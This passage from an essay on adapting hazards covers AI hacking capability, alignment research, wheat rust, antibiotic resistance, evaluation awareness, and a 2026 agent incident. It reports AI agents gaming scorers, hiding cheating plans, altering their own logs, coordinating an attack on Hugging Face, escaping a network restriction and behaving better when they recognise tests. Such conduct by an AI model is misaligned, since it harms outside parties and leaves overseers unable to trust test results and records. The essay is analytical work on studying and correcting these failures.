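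AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no planted route. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

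Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several weaknesses in the Zero Energy result: a router fault let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, one of the main protections in Windows was switched off for technical reasons, and no security team was watching. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work. The result therefore doesn't show that these models could break into a well-run bank, but it does show very fast progress between two generations of model and how hard it is to build a test that lasts. At the February rate, the best models' task length doubles in about the time it took AISI to build one range.

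### How long until everyone has it

The companies that make the strongest models usually keep them closed, so customers can use them only through the companies' own services. This lets the companies monitor use and ban customers who misuse the models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and alter it, including by removing its safeguards, and its developer cannot recall it.

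AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model in July was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. It matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on short tasks, but on The Last Ones it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has many more of them.

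Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a lag of six to seven months on an index of hacking tests from the research group Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported this result in *The Epoch Brief* in October. On Epoch AI's general index, open models have trailed by only four months since January. Some open models are further behind on hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3, a prominent Chinese model, was significantly weaker than the latest closed models.

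The lag and the doubling time together determine how far apart the two kinds of model are:

open model's task length ÷ best closed model's task length = 2^(−lag ÷ doubling time)

If the length of tasks that AI models can do doubles every 4.7 months, an open model four months behind the best closed model can do tasks 55% as long, and one seven months behind can do tasks 36% as long. Faster progress widens this gap in task length but gives defenders no more time. With a lag of five and a half months, they have to prepare for a 1.6-fold increase in task length if the doubling time is eight months, and a 2.3-fold increase if it is 4.7 months.

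### One buffer, with dates

Toner's adaptation buffer, the time to prepare before a capability spreads, can now be estimated from published dates for one kind of attack. Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts on a test of building complete attacks from flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 50 of 410.

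Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but held back the downloadable version to do safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The download was out by 1 October, because Anthropic had by then made an altered copy with weaker safeguards. The buffer therefore lasted between four and six months. Toner would start counting from the first clear forecast, which could make the buffer longer. But Mythos Preview was well above the trend that AISI had measured in February, so anyone forecasting from that trend would have expected this level of skill later than it came.

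Whether repairs can be made within four to six months depends on who has to make them. The 2024 edition of an annual analysis of data breaches by Verizon, an American telecoms company, found that organisations took 55 days to install half of the available fixes for flaws that attackers were known to be using. After a year, 8% of the flaws were still open. If organisations fixed the same percentage of the remaining flaws each month between those two points, about a third of all the flaws would have been open after four months and about a quarter after six.

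That calculation favours the defenders, because it assumes somebody finds every flaw and writes a fix on the first day of the buffer. If a software company finds a flaw in the third month, its customers have one to three months left to install the fix. However, attackers never use most published flaws, and a sensible organisation repairs its most exposed machines first. The buffer is long enough for a company that updates its systems every week, but too short for a hospital that runs old equipment and needs the supplier's permission to change it.

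### The race that starts with each repair

A fix can also help attackers, because anyone who compares the old code with the new can work out what was wrong. Skilled people have long done this by hand, and they have been getting faster. Mandiant, Google's security company, found that among exploited flaws, the average time between a fix and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023.

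In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could do this work alone. Mozilla publishes changes to the Firefox browser's code before it sends users the new version. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, call the time between publishing a fix and its arrival on users' machines the patch gap. Mozilla describes security fixes as ordinary improvements to avoid drawing attention to them (KIberblick, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, 2026). Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, some simple tools and whatever was public on the day that version came out, and told it to look for fixes that users did not yet have.

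The AI model GLM 5.3 picked out the security fixes and built web pages that could read files from any visitor's computer. It did this without further help for six versions of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Those versions were current between 17 September and 26 October, so each was current for about a week on average. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report, says that each attack took the model between 12 and 48 hours. Mozilla's weekly updates are very fast by software industry standards, but they were too slow to keep ahead of these attacks.

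The same method failed against Chrome, even after Epoch spent roughly $100,000 on attempts. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that better instructions or a stronger model could change that result. For now, the failure is decent evidence that some widely used software can withstand the best open models. The attacks on Firefox depended on an unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered each time. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, after Epoch reported it.

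Defenders therefore have two deadlines. The first is the end of the buffer, the months in which software companies can find flaws before attackers have equally good tools. After that, each time a fix is published, users have only days to install it before attackers can exploit the flaw. Early access to a strong model helps a great deal with the first deadline but much less with the second, which depends on how quickly people install updates.

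### What early access has achieved

Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programmes give selected defenders early access to strong hacking models. Firefox is the best example of what such access can do. In early 2026 Anthropic's Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Anthropic then spent about $4,000 trying to get the same model to turn flaws into working attacks. The model succeeded twice, and only in a test version with some of the browser's protections removed. In April Mozilla released a version of Firefox that fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview.

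Mozilla probably could not have found so many flaws that quickly with human researchers alone. Yet the April repairs did not keep Firefox safe for the rest of the year. By October an open model was breaking into the fully protected browser for a quarter of what Anthropic had spent on its two limited successes. The repairs may have made that attack harder, but nobody has tested an unrepaired version for comparison.

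Finding flaws is also easier than fixing them. When Anthropic announced Glasswing in April, it said that over 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unfixed. Most of that delay was unavoidable so early in the programme, because volunteers maintain much of the world's shared software and must check each reported flaw, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else.

The competition that DARPA and ARPA-H funded gives clearer figures because its organisers knew how many flaws they had planted. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reports that in the August 2025 final, seven teams' AI systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77%) and repaired 43 of them, at about $152 per fix. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found only 37%. The systems also found 18 flaws in real software that the organisers had not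 planted.

Writing the fix costs $152, which is little compared with the damage a flaw can do. The agencies seem to have recognised that getting the tools used would be harder, because they set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who could show that operators of critical infrastructure were using them. AI can now write a security fix within hours, but the people who must install it often gain little from hurrying, since most of them will not be attacked that week. New wheat varieties, by contrast, took a long time to breed, but farmers adopted them quickly because they were profitable.

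### Whether safety research can speed up too

Repairing software protects people from human attackers, but protection from a misaligned system depends on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intended. AI might speed up this research too.

In April 2026 Anthropic described an experiment of this kind, in which nine copies of Opus 4.6 worked as researchers. They had to find better ways for a weak model to train a stronger one, which is a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The measure of success was

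gap recovered = (trained model − weak model) ÷ (best possible − weak model)

where each term is a score on the same test, and "best possible" is what the strong model scores when it learns from correct answers. If the weak model scores 60, the strong one could score 80, and the weak model's teaching brings it to 70, the method has recovered half of the gap.

Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap. The nine copies recovered 97% within another five days. Their work took about 800 hours in total and cost around $18,000, or $22 an hour.

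The comparison somewhat favours the AI researchers because nine of them worked around the clock and the humans did not. More seriously, the best method made no clear difference when Anthropic tried it on one of its commercial models. The copies also looked for ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On some tasks the most common answer was usually right, so one copy had the strong model choose it and ignored the weak model. The human researchers caught this and discounted it.

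Anthropic had picked a problem with an automatic score, so the copies could test hundreds of ideas and keep the ones that worked. Software repairs can also be scored automatically, because a tester can run the old attack against the new code. Much of alignment can't be scored this way, because researchers often can't tell whether retraining has changed a system's aims or taught it to hide them, and working faster doesn't help with that. Automated research should therefore help most with the parts of the problem people already know how to measure.

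Developers also use the same models to build more capable AI. If AI made both safety and capability research three times as fast, the amount of safety research for each advance in capability would stay the same. But the slower parts of the response, such as passing laws, training inspectors and installing updates, would have only a third as much time. The amount of safety research per advance would increase only if safety research sped up more than capability research, which depends on how developers divide their computing power and staff.

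### Vaccines and buildings

Biological defence has a larger share of steps that computers cannot speed up. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna finished designing its vaccine two days later. Regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after the genome was published. Trials in people and the review of their results took 277 of those days. If AI had made everything before the trials ten times faster, those first 65 days would have shrunk to about seven, and the vaccine would still have taken 284 days, only 17% less.

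The main trial took months because Moderna had to give volunteers two injections, four weeks apart, and then wait for enough of them to catch Covid-19 in their ordinary lives. The 30,000 volunteers received either the vaccine or a placebo. In the end 196 caught the disease, 185 of whom had received the placebo. Governments saved time by paying for factories before the results came in, but it still took until the autumn of 2021 for half of the world's people to receive a first dose of any vaccine.

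An attacker also faces physical steps, which is why Kapoor and Narayanan want to screen orders for synthetic DNA. But once released, a virus copies itself, whereas factories have to make every dose of vaccine. The defences that would work soonest are therefore the ones people install beforehand, such as the air filters in Buterin's imagined pandemic, but these take years to fit because builders have to visit each building. Screening is an exception because it runs on software, so DNA suppliers that already use it can update it in a day when a new threat appears.

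AISI warns against generalising from its hacking results to other abilities, and nobody has measured as carefully how far open models trail in biology. If the lag there were also four to seven months, it would be shorter than the time it took to develop the fastest vaccine in history. An international coalition that funds vaccines wants to cut that time to 100 days, mostly by developing and testing prototypes for whole families of viruses before an outbreak. This only works if somebody pays for the trials in years without one.

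### Who is ahead

In computer security, defenders with money and modern systems are probably keeping up. They get the strongest models months before most attackers do, they can fix a flaw once for everyone, and software as carefully built as Chrome has so far withstood attacks by an open model. Other defenders are worse off. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could take over some British company networks unaided, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* adds that many real networks may be less secure than the one in AISI's test.

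Haigh expects open models as good at hacking as Astra during 2027. He advises organisations to repair flaws within hours and to disconnect old systems they cannot repair or monitor. He also says that none of this advice is new, which is discouraging, since organisations have ignored it for years mostly because following it is expensive and disruptive. Large public projects move even more slowly. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, the British intelligence agency GCHQ is building a national defence system that uses AI and may need five years to finish it. At a doubling every 4.7 months, that is nearly 13 doublings. The trend is unlikely to continue that long, but a system designed for the attacks of 2026 will face quite different ones by the time it is finished.

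Recent attacks don't show whether defences can keep pace with AI. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry. These show that attackers are using AI, but criminals and spies broke into governments before they had it, and nobody knows how many attacks AI has helped defenders stop.

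Better evidence would come from tracking together, each year, how long it takes to turn a published fix into a working attack and how long it takes for 90% of the affected machines to get the fix. If the patching time falls faster than the attack time, defence is gaining. Firefox's result is one data point for the attack time, and Verizon's survey measures something close to the patching time, but they cover different software in different years. It would also help to know what share of serious flaws defenders find before attackers do.

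For whole networks, the most informative test would pit the best available attacking model against a security team using the best available defending model, and would be repeated on the same network with each new generation of models. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the next version of Zero Energy will start some attacks from outside the network and others from inside. AISI has also said it will add active defences to its ranges. Until it does, its results measure how fast attackers are improving against defenders who don't respond.

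## Whether failures can be learned from when the system itself reacts

A software repair changes what attackers try next. Some hazards also react to countermeasures without any intention, and farmers have dealt with these the longest. Stem rust, a fungus that attacks wheat, keeps producing new strains. If farmers plant a variety that resists the common strains, a rare strain that can still infect it has no competition and spreads.

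### Running to keep wheat yields level

The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode estimated how much work such hazards demand in *The Red Queen and the Hard Reds* (2002). The title refers to the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place, and to hard red wheats. American wheat growers produced about four times as much per hour of work in 1909 as in 1839, but yields per acre hardly changed. Earlier historians therefore gave machines such as the reaper most of the credit and plant breeding very little.

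Olmstead and Rhode replied that keeping yields level was an achievement. Insects, diseases and weeds got worse throughout the period, and yields would have fallen steeply if farmers had kept planting the old varieties in the old ways. By 1919, about four-fifths of American wheat land grew varieties that nobody had planted in the country before 1873. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that new varieties and growing methods account for roughly half of the rise in output per hour between 1839 and 1909.

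That half includes hardier wheats that let farmers settle the cold, dry plains, so it overstates the effort that went into resisting pests. Later surveys of American agricultural scientists measured the maintenance work more directly. About a third of research on farm production went into preserving past gains in the 1980s, and about two-fifths by the late 2000s.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that breeders raise yields by 1% a year and evolving pests lower them by 1%. Yields stay level, and anyone who looked only at the harvest would think the breeders were achieving nothing. If the breeders stopped, yields would fall by about 18% over 20 years (0.99^20 ≈ 0.82).

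Individual varieties could fail quickly. North Dakota's breeders released Ceres, a wheat that resisted the common strains of stem rust, in 1926. Two years later scientists identified a strain that could infect it, and in 1935 that strain destroyed much of the crop. Farmers switched to a variety called Thatcher, which resisted stem rust until another new strain spread across the northern plains in the early 1950s. The government also tried to slow the fungus's evolution. Stem rust mixes its genes by reproducing sexually on barberry bushes, so from 1918 a federal programme destroyed millions of the bushes.

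By the 1990s stem rust seemed to be under control, and research on it had dwindled. Then in 1998 scientists in Uganda found it on wheat carrying a resistance gene that much of the world's crop relied on.

Simon argued that the inventions a shortage prompts stay useful after the shortage ends. Glass fibre has stayed useful, but a rust-resistant wheat loses its value as the rust evolves. Innovation can control a hazard like rust for a century or more, as it did in the United States, but only while somebody keeps funding it, even in years when nothing seems wrong.

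### Antibiotics

Bacteria adapt to antibiotics in much the same way, because each dose kills the susceptible ones and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. According to PAHO's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025), about one in six laboratory-confirmed infections in 2023 was resistant to treatment. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose for more than 40% of monitored antibiotics. Nearly half of countries reported no data for 2023, and the countries with the worst problems often had the weakest monitoring.

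Hawkins, Towse and Adler (2025) explain in *Missing Pieces of the Puzzle to Address Market Failures for Antibiotics* why a shortage of working antibiotics often fails to reward whoever invents a new one. Doctors keep a new antibiotic in reserve while the older ones still work, to give bacteria fewer chances to adapt to it, so its maker sells very little. Sales may rise once the older drugs fail, but by then the patent may have expired, and other companies can sell cheap copies.

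Few drugs remain commercially viable after that delay. *Addressing antimicrobial resistance*, a review of the field, estimates that bringing an antibiotic through clinical trials costs about $1.5 billion, including the cost of failures. A company then has 8 to 12 years of exclusive sales and needs around 10 to break even. The number of large drug companies with active antibiotic research fell from 18 in 1990 to 6 in 2016. CIDRAP's *Report highlights 'spots of progress' in a challenging landscape for new antibiotics* describes a more recent assessment of seven large companies, in which just three were doing much of the work.

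The supply of new drugs reflects this. WHO's *Antimicrobial resistance* reports that the number of antibacterial treatments in clinical trials fell from 97 in 2023 to 90 in 2025, and that only 15 of the 90 count as innovative. Regulators have approved 17 new drugs against the most important bacteria since July 2017, but only two belong to a new chemical class, and bacteria that resist one drug often resist others in the same class.

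Britain now pays for some antibiotics by subscription. The health service gives the maker £5 million to £20 million a year for up to 15 years, however much of the drug doctors prescribe. The company earns money even while the drug is held in reserve, so it has no reason to push doctors to use it. The payments total at most £300 million, or roughly $400 million. Hawkins and his co-authors cite estimates that a new antibiotic needs a reward of $2 billion to $4 billion, so the scheme works only if other countries pay as well.

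Hawkins and colleagues also show how hard it is to price protection against a rare disaster. In one scenario for the drug ceftazidime-avibactam, there is a 1% chance of a major outbreak of resistance within ten years. If it happened, having the drug would be worth 5,839 years of life in full health. The average benefit is 1% of that, or 58 years, worth about £1.2 million at £20,000 a year. A government determined to have the drug ready for the outbreak might pay up to £115.6 million on top of that. They offer this as an illustration and do not recommend the larger figure. But a buyer who goes by the average would miss most of what worries people about resistance.

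Yet deaths have grown more slowly than this bleak market suggests. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (2024) estimates that resistance caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021. The global death rate from resistance rose only slightly between 1990 and 2019. Such deaths more than halved among children under five from 1990 to 2021, but rose by more than 80% among people aged 70 and over.

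The study attributes much of the improvement among children to preventing infections. It forecasts 1.91 million deaths from resistance in 2050, or 8.22 million counting everyone who dies with a resistant infection. An influential 2016 review had forecast 10 million a year. Better care and wider access to existing antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, while new drugs against one major group of bacteria could prevent 11 million deaths from resistance.

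People can limit the harm from an adapting hazard without adapting faster than it does. Clean water protects people whether or not the bacteria in dirty water are resistant to antibiotics, and clean air would similarly protect them from a new virus.

### When a system can recognise the test

Doctors can detect a drug-resistant strain of bacteria because it grows in a laboratory dish containing the drug. The bacteria can't recognize the test and behave differently. But an AI system may be able to tell a test from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave better in the test.

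*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models could tell tests from real conversations. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would correctly identify which was the test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for human raters. Later in 2025, Anthropic reported that in one automated audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13% of conversations. Models can recognise a test without mentioning it, so 13% is a minimum. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the ability to recognise tests had become more common and was making pre-release testing less reliable.

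Models seem to behave differently when they think they are being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put models in an invented company where they could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 55.1% of the time when it wrote that the situation seemed real, and 6.5% of the time when it wrote that it was probably in a test. This doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour, because something else might explain both.

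A gap like that can make a safety record improve when nothing else has. Let *q* be the share of tests a system recognises, *a* its rate of misbehaviour when it recognises one, and *b* its rate when it doesn't. Then

measured misbehaviour = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

Suppose a system misbehaves 6.5% of the time when it recognises a test and 55.1% of the time when it doesn't, as in Anthropic's experiment. If it recognises 90% of tests, it misbehaves in about 11% of them. If its successor recognises 99%, it misbehaves in about 7%. The developer would record a fall of more than a third, but both systems would still misbehave 55% of the time in real situations of the same kind. Although the cod were not reacting to them, Canada's fisheries scientists had a similar problem when catch rates held up as the cod disappeared.

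Training against bad behaviour can make test results harder to interpret. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take secret actions against its instructions. Its rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests. They also found that models took fewer secret actions when they were more aware of being tested, so they could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

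OpenAI researchers have observed more directly that correcting a model can teach it to hide its misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat on programming tasks. With a strong enough penalty, the model stopped writing down the plans but continued to cheat. They recommended that developers leave a model's written reasoning alone during training, so that people can still learn from it.

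These experiments don't show that the models were protecting a lasting aim. Training that rewards whatever looks good to a grader can produce both results. Either way, the developer can no longer learn much from the test about how the model behaves outside it.

Car regulators eventually dealt with cars that were deliberately designed to behave differently when tested. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and made diesel engines run more cleanly during it. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers in West Virginia helped expose the difference by measuring exhaust from cars on the road. AI developers can likewise monitor systems in ordinary use, which works well for finding frequent, minor faults but poorly for finding out whether a system would do something catastrophic if it had the chance.

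### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 one of OpenAI's tests turned into a real attack. The company was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which AI agents try to turn known software flaws into working attacks and a program scores the results. The agents are models that use tools to work through long tasks on their own. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to use could not do what the task required.

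*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what followed. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which tests advanced AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety organisation. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task set up a place where agents could leave messages for one another. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using it. By 13 July, about 1,200 had joined and sent over 70,000 messages and files.

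About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined anyway. One agent handed out hundreds of jobs, and others passed parts of those jobs on. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others.

The agents wanted a passing score. Within hours they had found a way to produce the right answer to any task, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents expected, so they could have submitted the answers they already had.

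The agents also worked on ways to alter the records of their actions, because they expected the scorer to read them. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained successful alterations, all small. Air accident investigators don't face this problem, because aircraft don't alter their own flight recorders. The agents' records were still good enough to reconstruct most of the attack, partly because the agents had written out their reasoning so freely.

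The incident is strong evidence that many AI systems can cooperate against their developers' instructions without anyone telling them to, but weaker evidence for the takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. The agents were trying to pass a test, and neither their messages nor their reasoning points to a longer-term plan. At least one agent refused to take part and described another's activity as malicious.

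But people did not notice quickly. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). By then almost 12 days had passed since the first message. Smaller incidents had occurred earlier, during training, but the outside investigation did not cover them, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI had missed a warning.

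### Who gets to investigate

Aviation learns from crashes partly because investigators don't need the airline's permission. Wijk and his co-authors worked at OpenAI's offices by invitation, for six days in total. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unedited records and let them return twice when they needed more data. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. The records were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of them.

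The investigators also acknowledge that if they were too harsh, companies might not invite anyone in after the next serious incident, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their findings, but even an honest investigator has a reason to be gentle when he depends on the next invitation.

A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a forum post of the findings, blamed OpenAI for setting such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash, required by law if companies would not agree to it.

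The most important question outside the investigation's scope was whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to ask whether particular training runs taught a system to misbehave, and whether the developer's fixes would reliably deal with the cause. METR accepts that such investigations could take weeks or months.

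### What the companies did next

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning meant to prepare the models for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. The company kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later, it began giving customers access to GPT-6 Astra.

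In late July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April. On 31 August it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

These measures did not end the problem. On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and within days said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (Associated Press, 2026) instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional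 safeguards, so the decision remained its own.

A few days later, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. AISI's tests of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, measured how well that model could hack, so they provide little evidence about whether it stays within its instructions when nobody has asked it to attack anything.

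A decision Anthropic made in February makes the pauses look rather different. Since 2023 its safety policy had included a promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate for the systems it was building. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that a new version dropped this promise, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and reports on risk.

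This is close to the prediction of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, in which the leader can take more precautions when its lead is larger. Worry about less careful rivals is a reasonable motive, but under the new policy the company's willingness to correct a failure depends partly on how close its rivals are, which is unrelated to how serious the failure is.

Anthropic paused some training in August, six months after dropping the promise, so a company can pause without having promised to. That pause lasted weeks and covered only part of its work, and its main rival had also paused. The promise would have mattered most if the company had needed a long pause while a competitor was catching up, which did not happen in 2026.

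### Two readings of 2026

One can read these events as engineers learning to correct failures, which is roughly how Pinker expects them to make AI safe. Tens of thousands of agents ran in a single experiment, and the worst result was a break-in at another company, from which both companies recovered. OpenAI found the cause, let outsiders in and delayed profitable work. In July the victim announced the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, but in September OpenAI itself stopped the run, and the agent had done nothing worse than contact a chatbot. OpenAI then caught GPT-6.1 in internal tests before any customer could use it.

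The other reading is that the companies' corrections are lagging behind the systems. An agent got outside its limits ten weeks after the July attack, despite a pause and stronger controls in between. At the rate AISI measured in February, the length of hacking task a model can complete would have grown by about 40% in those ten weeks. GPT-6.1's test results suggest that OpenAI was still training models that exceed their instructions. On this view, the companies have repaired their controls, but the next system will be better at finding gaps in them.

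Both readings fit much of the same evidence, because a company can detect an escape without preventing the behaviour behind it. The companies seem to have improved at detection, but there is much less sign that they have removed the cause. In wheat and medicine, a defence that leaves the cause in place has to be renewed continually. This can be good enough for a long time if each failure is survivable, as all of those in 2026 were, but not if a failure would leave nobody to make the repair.

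However, a few months and a handful of incidents are very little evidence. The companies also decide most of what the public learns about them, and an honest company that looks hard for failures will seem worse than one that doesn't look.

### Evidence that would separate them

Counting incidents won't show whether developers are learning from failures, because companies are running more and more agents. Suppose a developer cuts serious escapes from one per million runs to one per two million, but runs ten times as many agents. It will have five times as many escapes, even though each agent is safer. Aviation authorities avoid this confusion by reporting accidents per million flights. AI companies could report incidents per million hours of agents' work, and how long people took to notice each one. If correction is working, the rate of serious incidents should fall faster than the use of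 agents grows, and people should notice incidents sooner.

They would also need an estimate of the incidents that nobody noticed. Biologists have a method for counting fish that would help. If two independent monitoring teams examine the same agents' work, then

total incidents ≈ (found by first team × found by second team) ÷ found by both

Suppose one team finds 40 incidents, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20, or 60. Together the teams have found 50 different incidents, so both have missed about ten. The method assumes that an incident one team misses is no harder than average for the other to find. A system that hid its conduct well would hide it from both, and the estimate would be too low. A monitoring team can partly check for this by planting known examples of well-hidden misbehaviour and counting how many the other teams catch.

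If next year's incidents come from new kinds of failure, developers are learning from the old ones, even if the total doesn't fall. But if agents keep exceeding their assigned limits to raise a score, developers have not applied the lesson of July to training. Outside investigators could test a fix by giving models from before and after it the same opportunities to misbehave, in settings taken from ordinary work that the models are unlikely to recognise as tests. A fix that works only when the model expects a test does little to prevent failures in ordinary work.

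The pauses also need a harder test. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in August, so neither lost much ground to the other. OpenAI must have lost something by withdrawing GPT-6.1, but it was already selling GPT-6 Astra. Better evidence would come from a company whose best model fails a safety test while a rival is already selling one as capable. If the company held its model back until it was fixed, that would show that correction does not depend on having a lead. Since February, Anthropic's policy has not committed the company to holding a model back in that situation.

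## Substitution when people are what is replaced

Simon called people the ultimate resource because their minds find substitutes for scarce materials. AI can now do some of that thinking. The world should solve its problems faster if AI adds to human effort, but if AI replaces people, they may lose the income and influence that made companies and governments work on their problems.

### More researchers

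Simon welcomed population growth partly because it produces inventors. On that view AI is good news, since a company can start another copy of a model in minutes, while a human researcher takes 25 years or more to raise and educate. In its simplest form,

new ideas per year = number of researchers × ideas per researcher

If a million researchers each have one useful idea per year, adding nine million AI researchers of equal ability raises the yearly total from one million ideas to ten million.

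In practice researchers duplicate one another's work, and they find the easier ideas first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) allows for both with the formula

growth rate of technology = α × *S*^0.75 ÷ *A*^2.4

where *S* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. Ten times as many researchers make technology grow about 5.6 times as fast (10^0.75 ≈ 5.6). But each doubling of the technology level divides the growth rate by about 5.3 (2^2.4 ≈ 5.3), so by the time technology has doubled, progress is nearly back to its old pace.

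Lasting acceleration therefore requires the number of researchers to keep growing quickly. The human population can't grow that fast, but AI developers can add AI researchers by buying more chips and making their models cheaper to run. If the effective number of researchers grew fivefold a year for a decade, technology would reach about 50 times its starting level under the formula, which is more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate.

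That result depends on extra researchers having something useful to do. Many experiments have to be done in sequence, and more scientists can't make a crop ripen sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers a version in which progress depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers, so going from one million to ten million speeds it up by only a sixth. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) raises a similar problem for AI research, where extra AI researchers may have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

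Economists disagree about how much these limits matter. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that the growing difficulty of finding ideas may be only a minor friction once AI can do research. Most of the growth models reviewed in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) give the limits more weight, because the steps that are hardest to automate hold back the rest, though one of these models still allows explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough. The historical record supports caution. Charles Jones, cited in Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the editor of an economics journal, observes that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electrification, antibiotics and the internet spread.

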